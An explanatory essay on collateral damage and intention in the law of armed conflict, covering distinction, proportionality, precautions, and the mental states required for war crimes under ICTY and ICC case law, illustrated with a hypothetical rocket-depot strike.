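# Collateral damage and intention in the law of armed conflict

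## What the law of war says about harm to civilians

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, is the part of international law that governs the conduct of war. It applies regardless of who was right to start the fighting, so a State that invades and a State that resists the invasion owe the same duties to civilians. Ney (2020) made this point for American forces as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, in *Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program*.

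The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but it lets an armed force attack soldiers, a bridge or an ammunition dump even if the force expects to kill civilians nearby, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Soldiers and journalists call such harm collateral damage, and the legal term is incidental harm. The same bomb might kill the same ten people in either kind of attack, so the difference between a war crime and a lawful strike seems to depend on the attacker's intention, which nobody else can observe.

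### Civilians, attacks and military objectives

Most of the working definitions come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Conventions mainly protected people already in enemy hands, such as prisoners and the inhabitants of occupied territory, and offered little to people under bombardment. According to *Towards a Better Understanding of the Concept of 'Indiscriminate Attack'* (van der Wilt, 2021), the drafters deliberately left out rules on methods of warfare because these would have overloaded the text and made States less likely to ratify it.

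Under article 50 of the Protocol, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few similar groups, such as a militia fighting on a State's side. This includes people who matter a good deal to a war effort, such as an engineer in a missile factory. The factory is a lawful target but the engineer is not, so the engineer's death in a raid on the factory counts as incidental harm. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and the presence of a few soldiers in a crowd of civilians does not make the crowd a lawful target.

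Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". Because the definition includes defence, an army that shells invaders in one of its own towns is carrying out attacks, and it has the same duties to the townspeople as it would to the enemy's civilians.

A military objective is an object that an armed force may attack. Under Article 52, the object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, or present or planned use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change within a day. A school becomes a military objective when troops store shells in it and may stop being one when they take the shells away. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving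 the military. Since a 2023 revision, the US Law of War Manual has described a similar legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

### The order of the rules

The first rule is distinction, under which Articles 48, 51 and 52 require attackers to direct attacks at combatants or military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. No military advantage, however great, justifies an exception. A trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court for the wars there in the 1990s, had suggested that military necessity might justify a direct attack on civilians. Van der Wilt recounts that the appeals chamber overturned that finding in 2004 and held the ban to be absolute. An attack also breaks the rule when the attacker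 aims it at nothing in particular. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, gives the examples of a blindly fired artillery shell and of weapons that nobody can aim or contain, such as balloon-borne bombs and biological agents.

An attacker with a lawful target must still take precautions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize incidental harm, and warn civilians when circumstances allow. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear midway that the target is civilian. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep its military objectives out of densely populated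 areas and to move its civilians away from them. The attacker's obligations still apply if the defender ignores these duties or uses civilians as shields.

Proportionality then applies to the harm that remains. Planners compare the incidental harm they expect with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate, and they must not attack if the harm would be excessive. Because the test depends on what planners expect, a strike that kills far more people than anyone could have foreseen does not break the rule for that reason alone. A strike that they expected to do excessive harm breaks it even if everyone survives.

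The treaty does not number these steps. Article 57 lists the ban on excessive attacks among the precautions, while *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (Sari, 2025) describes a sequence that starts with distinction and puts precautions after proportionality. Putting precautions second follows the order of planning, since planners cannot estimate the harm from a strike before choosing the bomb and the hour. All the duties apply in either order, so a strike whose expected harm is not excessive is still unlawful if its planners passed over a feasible way to spare more civilians.

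Governments at the Geneva conference that drafted the Protocol disagreed about whether the law should tolerate any foreseen killing of civilians. Several, including Romania, Iraq and Egypt, opposed writing down a proportionality rule at all because they thought it would permit attacks that kill civilians. Others replied that soldiers and civilians are often so close together that no army would honour a total ban. According to Sari, the negotiators reached agreement once they had tied the rule to the precautions in article 57. Sari concludes more generally that States will not obey rules that would make them lose the war, and that rules protect nobody if they are not obeyed. This prediction about how States behave is plausible, but it supports only the case for some tolerance and does not establish how much.

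American doctrine reaches the same conclusion from military necessity, which justifies lawful measures needed to defeat an enemy quickly. According to the manual excerpts in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), necessity justifies some of the incidental harm that inevitably comes with lawful action, and proportionality limits the amount. Necessity cannot override the law of war, however. From the late nineteenth century until the Second World War, Germany argued that it could, but the war crimes tribunals after 1945 rejected the argument.

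### Where the rules come from

Additional Protocol I binds the States that have ratified it, 175 of them by June 2025 according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. For these States the equivalent rules come from customary international law, which forms when States follow a practice consistently and regard it as legally binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of a study of custom for the International Committee of the Red Cross, concluded that State practice makes proportionality binding in both wars between States and civil wars. Ney's instructions to American personnel also include distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, in terms close to the Protocol's. The remaining differences show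 up mostly in coalitions. According to *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of the US Army and Marine Corps manual, allies that interpret their obligations differently often attach conditions, or "caveats", to what their forces will do.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines the crimes for which the Court can try individuals.

### A State's breach and a person's crime

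When soldiers break the rules, both the State and individuals can be held responsible. Under article 91 of the Protocol, a State is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. The International Criminal Court tries only people, and article 25 of its Statute does not affect the responsibility of States. A court can therefore find a State in breach of the law over a strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

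That happens because a war crime always needs a guilty mental state and a State's breach often does not. The texts differ accordingly.

| Conduct | Rule for the State (Additional Protocol I) | Crime for the person (Rome Statute, wars between States) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Civilians "shall not be the object of attack" | "Intentionally directing attacks" against them |
| Attacking a military objective at excessive cost to civilians | Forbidden if the attack "may be expected" to cause excessive incidental harm | Launching the attack "in the knowledge" that the harm would be "clearly excessive" |
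| Failing to verify the target or to choose a safer method | Breach of article 57 | No separate crime |

The gap is even wider in civil wars, where the customary rule against disproportionate attacks applies but the Rome Statute does not make such attacks a crime. Van der Wilt finds no good reason for this difference and wants States to remove it.

The State's rules take some account of intention. Article 51 also forbids violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians, which plainly concerns what the attacker was trying to achieve. Lawyers disagree about how far the phrase "object of attack" refers to intention too. The duty to verify a target more clearly does not depend on intention, because it requires planners to do what is feasible whatever their aims.

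### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers distinguish four grades of guilty mind. The easiest way to tell them apart is to take one event, a bombing that destroys a house and kills the family inside, and vary only the state of mind of the officer who ordered it.

An officer acts with *purpose* when the aim is to cause civilian deaths, either as an end or as a means. For example, an officer might have a house bombed so that the deaths frighten the neighbours into leaving the village.

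An officer acts with *knowledge* when the officer is practically certain that a strike will kill civilians but does not aim to kill them. Lawyers also call this oblique or indirect intent. For example, an enemy mortar team is firing from a family's yard, and a drone shows the family indoors. The officer orders the strike to silence the mortar and would be glad if the family escaped in time.

*Recklessness* means consciously taking an unjustified risk. For example, an officer is reckless if he orders an aircraft to drop an unguided bomb from high altitude on a fuel dump, knowing that it may well hit nearby houses, when a guided bomb was available. The civil-law concept of *dolus eventualis* is similar but emphasizes the officer's attitude. Van der Wilt describes a commander who "reconciles himself" with the possible deaths.

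An officer is *negligent* when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed. For example, an officer orders a strike on a house listed as a weapons store, and the guided bomb lands exactly where it was sent. The listing was based on a month-old report, and nobody checked the house again before the strike. An ordinary check would have shown that a family had moved in.

The wreckage looks much the same in all four cases. Townley, a former legal adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, points out that outsiders can rarely establish what an attacker was aiming at without internal targeting data, which armed forces often classify.

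These grades do not correspond neatly to guilt. The officer who silences the mortar knows that civilians will die but may still be acting lawfully, if the harm is not excessive and no feasible precaution would have spared them. Yet article 30 of the Rome Statute defines intent to include both purpose and awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so the same officer intends the deaths in the Statute's sense. Only the definitions of the particular crimes, then, can keep a lawful strike from being a crime. Van der Wilt concludes that recklessness does not suffice for the crime of disproportionate attack. Additional Protocol I has its own list of grave crimes, which require a person to act "wilfully", and some courts read that word to include recklessness.

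A State can be responsible for an officer's negligent attack even when the officer is not criminally liable. Under article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it cancels the mental state that the crime requires. An officer who sincerely mistakes a home for a weapons store has not intentionally directed an attack at civilians, but the State may still have broken its duty to verify the target. Article 28 does make military commanders liable for negligence if they "should have known" about crimes by their troops and failed to prevent or punish them, but it applies only when someone under their command has committed a crime.

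The moral idea behind separating purpose from knowledge is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. In its usual form, the doctrine requires that the act be permissible in itself, that the harm be neither the goal nor the means to it, and that the good be great enough to justify the harm. Thomas Aquinas used it in the thirteenth century to explain how someone may kill an assailant while intending only to stay alive. Van der Wilt traces the Rome Statute's crime of disproportionate attack to this doctrine.

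The doctrine therefore depends heavily on what counts as intended, which raises the closeness problem. Suppose a soldier shoots through a hostage to hit the gunman behind. The soldier might claim to have intended only that the bullet pass through the hostage's body, not that the hostage die, since the plan would have worked just as well had the hostage survived. That sounds like an evasion, but it is hard to say how closely a harm must be tied to what an agent intends before it counts as intended too.

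### The rocket depot

In a hypothetical case, a rocket depot stands near an apartment block. The depot is a military objective, and the residents are civilians who take no part in the fighting. A commander who wants to destroy the depot has two options.

Option A is a small bomb, dropped at night. It has an 80% chance of destroying the depot and a 30% chance of killing 10 residents.

Option B is a large bomb. It has a 90% chance of destroying the depot and a 60% chance of killing 20 residents.

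## What it means to make civilians the object of attack

The commander knows that either bomb may kill people in the apartment block. The strike would be the war crime of attacking civilians only if the residents are the object of the attack, and lawyers disagree about what state of mind this requires. Some hold that the attacker must aim at people known to be civilians. Others think that consciously taking an unjustified risk of hitting civilians is enough.

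### The elements of the crime

Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute covers intentional attacks on a civilian population, or on individual civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps the judges interpret the Statute, divides the crime into five elements:

1. The accused aimed an attack at someone or something.
2. Its object was a civilian population, or civilians taking no direct part in hostilities.
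3. The accused meant those civilians to be its object.
4. The conduct was part of an international armed conflict.
5. The accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.

Article 8(2)(e)(i) creates the same crime for civil wars.

None of the elements of the crime requires injury. In *The Prosecutor v. Germain Katanga* (2008), which concerned a militia leader in eastern Congo, pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court therefore concluded that the attacker completes the crime by launching the attack. A sniper who fires at a woman queuing for water commits it even if the bullet misses, and so does a gun crew whose shells all fail to explode.

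The Yugoslavia tribunal defined the crime more narrowly. A 2004 appeal ruling, reproduced in the Case Matrix Network's online guide to international criminal law, required proof of death, serious injury or some result of similar gravity. The judges were not satisfied that international law had punished individuals for harmless attacks at the time of the Bosnian war. Additional Protocol I also requires death or serious injury before an attack on civilians becomes a grave breach. So although the sniper's missed shot breaches the State's duty under article 51, only the International Criminal Court, not the Yugoslavia tribunal, would treat it as the crime of attacking civilians.

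In the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, judges held that murder, rape and pillage can count as attacks if fighters use them as a method of warfare, according to an extract on the Case Matrix Network. The Katanga judges, however, confined the crime of attacking civilians to victims who have not yet fallen into the attackers' hands. Once troops control part of a village, killing the civilians there is the separate crime of wilful killing. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since rape and pillage usually happen after the attackers have taken control.

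### Recklessness at the Yugoslavia tribunal

In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) convicted General Stanislav Galić, whose Bosnian Serb corps had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. Under Additional Protocol I, it is a grave breach to make civilians the object of attack "wilfully". The judges took their definition of "wilfully" from the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol. It covers a person who wills an act and its consequences, and one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but it does not cover negligence.

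The tribunal kept this test to the end. In the 2008 appeal of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose forces had shelled Dubrovnik, its judges held that prosecutors must prove violence directed against civilians either "deliberately" or "through recklessness". The Case Matrix Network quotes this passage and a similar one from the 2016 judgment against Radovan Karadžić. In a 2013 extract on the Case Matrix Network, another trial chamber called the lower mental state *dolus eventualis*.

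An attacker can hit someone recklessly, but it is much harder to see how anyone could recklessly *direct* an attack at them. An attacker might be reckless about where a shell will land, who the people there are, or whether they will die. The Galić and Strugar formulas do not distinguish between these, and much of the later argument arises because lawyers interpret the formulas differently on this point.

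The Galić judges gave a separate test for civilian status. Prosecutors had to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" normally describes negligence, which the same judgment rules out. The judges narrowed the test for doubtful cases, where prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

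The judges also distinguished disproportionate attacks from attacks on civilians. To prove a disproportionate attack, prosecutors had to show that the attacker launched it wilfully, knowing of circumstances that created an expectation of excessive civilian casualties. The judges evidently did not think that every foreseen civilian death made civilians the object of an attack.

### Direct intent at the International Criminal Court

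Katanga's case arose from an attack in February 2003 on Bogoro, a Congolese village with a military camp of about 150 soldiers in the middle. The pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court wrote that the crime "first and foremost" requires *dolus directus* of the first degree, the civil-law term for purpose. The phrase "first and foremost" could be read to allow a lower mental state, but nothing else in their discussion suggests that one would be enough.

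An attacker can have two purposes at once. The judges described a force that attacks a village both to defeat its garrison and to destroy its population, because it thinks killing the inhabitants is the best way to hold the village afterwards. This force commits the crime even though the garrison is a lawful target. It would not commit the crime if it aimed only at the garrison, even if its commanders knew that villagers would die.

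According to the extract on the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges who convicted Katanga in 2014 accepted that the attackers might also have a military target, but required civilians to be the "primary object" of the attack, which is stricter than the 2008 reasoning. A commander who wanted equally to destroy the depot and kill the residents would be guilty on the 2008 reasoning but might escape conviction on the 2014 reasoning. The 2008 reasoning seems better on a methodical reading of the treaty text, because the Elements do not mention a primary object and an attack can have more than one object.

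The trial judges also held that an indiscriminate attack is not automatically an attack on civilians. It may count as one, especially when the harm to civilians is so great that the attacker appears to have meant it, but the attacker's state of mind decides the question.

### Article 30 and the word "will"

Article 30 of the Rome Statute supplies the mental state for every crime in the Statute "unless otherwise provided". It treats three kinds of element differently:

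| Kind of element | Example | What article 30 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Firing a gun | The person means to engage in it |
| Consequence | A death | The person means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" |
| Circumstance | The victim is a civilian | The person is aware of it |

The word "will" leaves little room for *dolus eventualis*, because a commander who thinks that residents may die, and accepts this, is not aware that they will die. One of the Court's pre-trial chambers nevertheless allowed it in 2007, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, but another rejected it in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. Later judgments have followed the Bemba decision.

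The phrase "unless otherwise provided" in article 30 allows a lower standard for particular crimes. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, for example, a recruiter of child soldiers is guilty if the recruiter "knew or should have known" that a child was under 15. The elements of attacking civilians contain no such words. John Dehn, a law professor, used "unless otherwise provided" to argue for a higher standard in the comments on *Targeting and the Concept of "Intent"*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He argued that the crime's own definition, which refers to intentionally directing attacks, demands more than article 30 does.

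According to the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges in Katanga regarded making civilians the object of an attack as conduct, so article 30 already requires that the attacker mean to do it. They added that the attacker must be aware that the victims are civilians. On this reading, the crime requires purpose without any extra mental element, and recklessness is not enough.

### Would recklessness make collateral damage a crime?

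Jens Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, has made the best-known case against the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. He argues that if recklessness about civilian deaths amounts to intentionally attacking civilians, then an attacker who bombs a lawful target knowing that civilians will die is also guilty, because knowledge is a more culpable state of mind than recklessness. A prosecutor could then win a conviction without showing that the harm was excessive, which would make the proportionality rule redundant.

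In the abstract quoted in Opinio Juris' *Ohlin on Targeting and the Concept of Intent*, Ohlin also argues that the framers of the Rome Statute excluded *dolus eventualis* and that the negotiators of Additional Protocol I never considered it. He also thinks the standard undermines the doctrine of double effect. In his post on Opinio Juris, he attributes the problem to a difference between legal cultures. Lawyers from many civil-law countries learn that *dolus eventualis* is a kind of intent, whereas American criminal lawyers find that idea close to nonsense. Ohlin accepts that a crime may be narrower than the rule of war behind it, since punishment should require more than a breach, but it would be strange for the crime to be wider, because soldiers would then go to prison for attacks the law of war allows.

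This argument is decisive against a standard that counts mere acceptance of possible deaths as intent, since almost every commander who fights near a town accepts that civilians may die. It is weaker against common-law recklessness, which requires an *unjustified* risk. A commander who has taken every feasible precaution and expects no excessive harm arguably runs a justified risk, and to decide whether it was justified, the court would have to weigh harm against advantage. Even so, a prosecutor could use recklessness to avoid the stricter crime of disproportionate attack, under which the attacker must know that the harm will be "clearly excessive". Ohlin is right that States would hardly have written that requirement if they had meant prosecutors to avoid it so easily.

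Recklessness about who the target is raises no such difficulty. Suppose a gunner sees figures on a ridge, thinks they may well be shepherds, and shells them anyway without checking. The gunner is aiming at those people. Punishing the gunner would not criminalise a lawful strike on a depot, because in an ordinary case of incidental harm the attacker has identified the target correctly. In the comments on the Opinio Juris post *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack*, Ohlin recognised that Adil Haque, who defends the recklessness standard, was mostly concerned with mistakes of this kind.

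There is also a practical reason for the law to treat recklessness as sufficient for the crime. A battery commander who fires into a town without caring what the shells hit may not want to kill civilians. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so judges who require purpose must either infer one that the commander may not have had or acquit.

### Aiming at a group and knowing who they are

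Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, agrees with Ohlin that recklessness is not enough at the International Criminal Court, but holds that knowledge is. On Opinio Juris he divides the crime into elements, as article 30 suggests. Directing an attack at a particular group is conduct, so the attacker must mean to do it. The group's civilian status is a circumstance, so the attacker need only be aware of it. The crime has no consequence element, because it does not require anyone to be harmed.

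This lets Heller answer the worry about collateral damage. Article 30 allows knowledge to substitute for purpose when a crime's definition includes a consequence, such as death, but the crime of attacking civilians is defined without one. A commander who aims at a depot and knows that residents will die does not intend to attack the residents, and that knowledge cannot substitute for the missing intention.

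Ohlin objected that Heller was using "intent" in two senses. Heller replied that the word has both senses in article 30. By the end of the exchange, they agreed that the attacker must at least target the group on purpose. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology.

Knowledge has to be enough for civilian status, because a rule that required the attacker to want his victims to be civilians would acquit almost everybody. A militiaman who shoots everyone in a street to empty it has no particular wish that they be civilians, and would be just as satisfied if a few were soldiers on leave.

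Heller concedes that the analysis is "probably not watertight". One weakness is that it depends heavily on a detail of drafting. As Heller points out, if the Statute had required harm to civilians, the same method would make a proportionate strike criminal. Another weakness is that the result depends on how someone describes the target. If a commander sends bombers to flatten a whole city block, depot and apartments together, one lawyer may call the block the target, with the residents in it, while another calls the depot the target and the rest a side effect. Heller's method can't be applied until somebody settles which description is right, which is a version of the closeness problem.

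### How much support recklessness has

Influential lawyers have supported the recklessness standard. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck wrote in their study of customary law for the Red Cross that people commit war crimes either intentionally or recklessly. Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first president, also accepted recklessness as sufficient. William Fenrick praised the Galić judgment as the "most thoughtful and elaborate decision to date" on unlawful attacks, though he was a legal adviser in the tribunal prosecutor's office, which had won the case.

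In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, Cox, a former legal adviser in the US Army, finds little support for the standard in its sources. Cox points out that the Red Cross study cites a single case, about the abuse of detainees in a prison camp. A guard normally has no military reason to use force on a detainee, whereas a soldier in battle has a duty to use force and often has poor information. Cox thinks a standard made for guards does not carry over to targeting.

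The Galić judges relied instead on the Red Cross commentary, and Cox shows that they adopted its definition without examining it. That definition rests largely on the commentary's own discussion of article 11, which protects people in enemy hands. The French text of the Protocol has *volontaire* in article 11 and *intentionnel* in article 85. The commentary's argument is that the two words mean the same because the English text has "wilful" in both articles. Cox is right that this argument is weak, but that does not show that "wilful" excludes recklessness, especially as many civil-law lawyers would count *dolus eventualis* as *intentionnel*.

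Cox's strongest evidence is the tribunal's convictions for attacks on civilians. The judges repeatedly stated the recklessness test, but Cox finds no case in which they convicted for recklessness alone. The Galić judges described the attacks on Sarajevo as "at the very least" indiscriminate, but Cox reads their findings as showing that Galić knew civilians were the target. In Strugar the judges found deliberate shelling, and in the case of Momčilo Perišić a deliberate campaign against civilians.

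Cox also argues that States make customary law and that tribunals only provide evidence of it. He cites declarations about the Protocol by the United Kingdom, Italy, Australia, New Zealand, Austria and Canada. Two common themes are that the rule limiting attacks to military objectives does not deal with collateral damage, and that courts should judge attackers on the information reasonably available at the time. The first point supports Ohlin. The second proves less than Cox suggests, because it protects soldiers from being judged in hindsight, but an attacker can still be reckless given the information available at the time.

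### The depot strike under each standard

The table below uses four versions of the depot strike to show the differences. In the first row, the commander aims only at the depot, and the odds are those already given. In the last row, the commander has no reliable identification of the building and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is a clinic. "Yes" means that the commander has committed the crime of attacking civilians.

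| The commander's aim and beliefs | Must aim at known civilians | Knowing that civilians will die is enough | Accepting that civilians may die is enough | Recklessness about the target's identity is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the depot, with either bomb | No | No | Yes | No |
| Aims at the depot, certain that residents will die | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aims at both the depot and the residents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
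| Aims at a building that may be a clinic | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ohlin and Heller belong in the first column of answers. So do the Katanga judges, apart from their disagreement about a "primary object". If the answer is "no", the commander is not guilty of this crime, but the strike may still be disproportionate, or the commander may have failed to take a feasible precaution.

If accepting civilian deaths were enough for guilt, a commander who used the small bomb at night to spare the residents would be a criminal, which is reason enough to reject that test. If guilt depended on the certainty of deaths, a commander who used the large bomb would, oddly, be innocent at a 60% risk and guilty at near certainty, whatever the depot's military value. The clinic is a harder case, because requiring knowledge would acquit a commander who recklessly risked patients' lives. A recklessness standard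 that applied only to the target's identity would convict him without criminalizing lawful strikes. This is the most defensible form of the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, but the text of article 30 does not allow it.

### Mistake and doubt

At the International Criminal Court, a commander who sincerely mistakes the clinic for the depot has a defence even if the mistake was careless, though judges may disbelieve a claim that makes no sense on the facts. Under the Galić test, an unreasonable mistake is no defence. This difference can decide a case. Heller, for example, thought that the American aircrew who destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 might have been reckless but had not acted with knowledge.

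Article 32 does not generally excuse mistakes about the law, however. A commander might, for example, bomb the home of a missile engineer, knowing who lives there, in the mistaken belief that weapons engineers are lawful targets.

Taken literally, the Protocol's presumption of civilian status might forbid attacks whenever any doubt remains, and in battle some doubt usually remains. The Galić judges at the ICTY made the presumption workable by holding that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. They applied the same test to objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

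The presumption does not relieve prosecutors of the burden of proof at trial. They cannot win a conviction just by showing that the victim's status was uncertain, because the accused also has the benefit of the doubt. A soldier who fires at someone whose status is in doubt can therefore break the rule without being guilty of the crime.

The United States long resisted a presumption of civilian status. Earlier versions of the Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one and warned that it might demand more certainty than war allows. The 2023 revision reversed this position. It does not specify how much information an attacker needs to overcome its presumption of protection, so in practice the presumption is close to the Galić test of reasonable belief. The presumption governs what American forces must do before attacking and creates no new crime.

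### Violence meant to spread terror

Article 51 separately bans violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror, and recklessness is not enough to break that ban. Bombing almost always frightens the people nearby, so if foreseeing that fear were enough to break the rule, armies could hardly fight near a town.

The ICTY judges who tried Galić were the first on any international court to rule on the crime of spreading terror among civilians. Prosecutors proposed that the violence must have actually caused terror, but the majority required only that this was its purpose. Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia dissented from the majority's treatment of the charge. The majority based the crime on a May 1992 agreement in which the warring parties had accepted article 51 of Additional Protocol I, and did not decide whether the crime also existed under customary law. The appeals judges held in 2006 that it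 did, and added that terror must be the principal aim of the violence but need not be the only one.

The ban on terrorizing civilians also covers threats, which the rule against attacking them does not. A general who broadcasts that his artillery will destroy a town by morning, in order to panic the inhabitants, may violate the ban before anyone fires. The Rome Statute has no equivalent crime, so prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would need an attack before they could charge him.

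An attack on a lawful target for a forbidden reason is a harder case. Suppose the commander cares little about the rockets and destroys the depot mainly so that the explosion will terrify the people in the apartments. The object of the attack is the depot, not the residents. The wording of article 51 still seems to forbid the strike. But the prosecutors in Galić's case defined the crime as requiring "unlawful acts or threats of violence", which would exclude the strike if it was otherwise lawful.

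## How foreseen civilian harm is weighed against military advantage

A commander who aims only at a military depot does not make nearby residents the object of the attack, but the strike may still be unlawful because of the harm it is likely to cause them. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this wording twice, first to forbid launching such an attack and then to require attackers to cancel or suspend it.

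### What the attacker expects

"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to the time before the attack, so compliance with the rule depends on the attacker's forecast rather than the outcome. In 2010, for example, German federal prosecutors declined to charge anyone over a NATO air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed civilians, but according to Sari the prosecutors considered proportionality inapplicable because the accused had expected no harm to civilians. As Nasu stresses in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, civilian deaths alone are therefore weak evidence that an attack broke the rule.

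An attacker's forecast of civilian harm must be careful as well as honest. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) reads "expected" as covering whatever harm a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen. The judges in the Galić case at the Yugoslavia tribunal used a similar standard, and later authorities have replaced the reasonable person with a reasonable commander. Attackers must use all the information reasonably available to them, so a staff that has watched a building for a week should foresee more than a helicopter crew with two minutes to decide. They must also use anything they know that most forces in their position would not.

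It is less clear how likely harm must be before an attacker "expects" it. Sari equates expected harm with harm that is probable or likely. Gillard thinks the word implies no particular degree of certainty, so planners must count all reasonably foreseeable harm and give it less weight if it is unlikely. Suppose the small bomb has a 30% chance of killing 10 residents. A planner might leave those deaths out under Sari's wording, but would have to count them, with reduced weight, under Gillard's reading. Gillard's reading is better, because otherwise an air force could treat a 30% chance of killing a hundred people as no expected harm, even if it launched such an attack every night.

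### Concrete and direct advantage

The advantage must be military. The legal pages of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, define a "concrete and direct" advantage as one that is "substantial and relatively close". This excludes speculative, barely perceptible or purely political gains. Destroying rockets the enemy could fire next week counts, but embarrassing its government does not. Gillard adds that weakening civilian morale does not count either.

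Officials do not always keep to this limit. In 2014 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court considered North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island with a military base. As Gillard recounts, the prosecutor thought the advantage was presumably to reassert control over nearby waters and to give "a demonstration of its military power in the area". Both gains sound at least partly political. The prosecutor declined to open an investigation, partly because many shells that missed could be expected to fall in the sea or on empty ground.

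At least ten States, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack "considered as a whole". Gillard gives the example of the Allied deception operation of 1944, which included attacks around Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy. Those attacks achieved little by themselves, so planners could assess their value only by considering the landings they protected. Gillard insists that planners must use the same scope for civilian harm as for military advantage, so they cannot credit a raid on Calais with the success of the Normandy landings and then count only the civilians killed in Calais.

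Harm from separate strikes is not added together to decide whether the proportionality rule has been broken. In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a long series of doubtful attacks might be unlawful because of its cumulative harm, but according to Gillard the idea has won little if any support. A long campaign could therefore kill thousands of civilians without any single strike causing excessive harm, although repeated heavy losses may show that the attacker is neglecting precautions.

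Because the advantage is only "anticipated", its weight also depends on the chance of success. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal made this argument against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. They weighted a target's value by the likelihood of neutralising it, and civilian harm by the likelihood that it would occur.

### When harm is excessive

The Red Cross's first draft of the rule used the word "proportionate". Some governments would not accept it, so the negotiators settled on "excessive". Neither the Protocol nor military manuals define "excessive". Gillard finds nothing to suggest that an attack breaks the rule only if the harm far outweighs the advantage.

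Some cases are easy to judge. In a Belgian manual's example, bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive. A Canadian manual describes an air strike on an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field, and the harm there would not be excessive. In 2006 Israel's High Court considered a hypothetical sniper firing from a porch. It said soldiers could shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, but could not bomb the building and harm scores of residents.

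Between these cases, the commander must make a reasonable value judgement in good faith. Nobody has established how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. It would be difficult to work this out from what armed forces do, because they usually classify the details of their decisions and often follow policies stricter than the law. NATO, for instance, allowed for no civilian casualties in its 2011 Libya campaign, but that policy does not show how many deaths it thought the law would have permitted. Armed forces also have procedures for estimating civilian harm before a strike, but these do not determine whether the harm would be excessive.

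The courts have not settled how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The Galić judges considered the shelling of a football match attended by about 200 people, between a fifth and a half of them soldiers. They called the expected harm clearly excessive. But they found that the gunners apparently did not know soldiers were there, so there was no military target whose value could be weighed against the harm.

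In the Gotovina case, the trial judges ruled that it was excessive to fire twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at a flat where an enemy leader was thought to be staying. The appeals judges criticised them for not making a concrete assessment of the military advantage. That criticism was fair, but the appeals judges did not show how to make such an assessment.

### The depot calculation

One way to compare the two bombs is to multiply each number of deaths by its probability. This gives the average number of deaths per strike if the commander could repeat it many times.

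- Option A, the small bomb: 0.3 × 10 = 3 expected deaths, with an 80% chance of destroying the depot.
- Option B, the large bomb: 0.6 × 20 = 12 expected deaths, with a 90% chance of destroying the depot.

The large bomb therefore costs nine more expected deaths for ten more percentage points of success.

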